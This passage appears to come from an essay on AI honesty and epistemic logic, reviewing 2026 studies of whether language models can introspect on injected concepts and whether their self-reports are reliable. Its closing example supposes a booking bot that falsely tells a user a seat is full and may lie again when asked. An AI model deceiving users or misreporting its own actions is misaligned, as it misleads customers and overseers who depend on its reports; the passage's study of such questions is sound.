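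Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to test introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added patterns of activity associated with known concepts to a model's activity, then asked the model about its internal state. The model sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. One model, given a pattern for text in capital letters, described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best of the models he tested, but he calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

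Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Introspection* that Qwen 32B, a smaller open model, denied in its answers that any injection had occurred, although signals of the injection were visible in its activity and weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. According to a post about the research, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague, mistaken and even poetic passages about "resonance and echoes" had similar effects.

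The original denial was false, and a signal inside the model registered the injection. But there is no reason to think the model was lying, since the denial served no evident aim. If the signal counts as a belief at all, this looks more like a failure of axiom 4, because the model was in that state but did not reliably believe that it was.

Critics doubt that these experiments measure introspection, because an injection might disturb the model and make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests for this by asking the model about unrelated facts after an injection, as well as about the injection. It argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

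In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The model must need privileged access to succeed, and it must form a representation *of* its own representations, which corresponds to the second B in $B_m B_m g$. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, a model had to predict labels derived from its own internal states, but classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. In the other, the model had to detect interference with its internal states, but it could not reliably distinguish this from interference with the text, so it may only have noticed that something was unusual.

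*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of research on injected concepts and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". One difficulty is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, regardless of what they can detect. He concludes that other explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. But he leaves the question open, because only the leading companies can run these tests on the models most likely to have the ability to introspect. He thinks researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

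For now, we can't safely assume that axioms 4 and 5 hold for a language model. If the booking bot answers "no" when we ask whether it lied about the seat, it may be lying again, or it may have no reliable belief about what it believed a moment ago. A "yes" is not conclusive either, because the conversation may show that the bot looked up the flight, found a seat and said "full". Any other model could work out from the same transcript that the reply was false.
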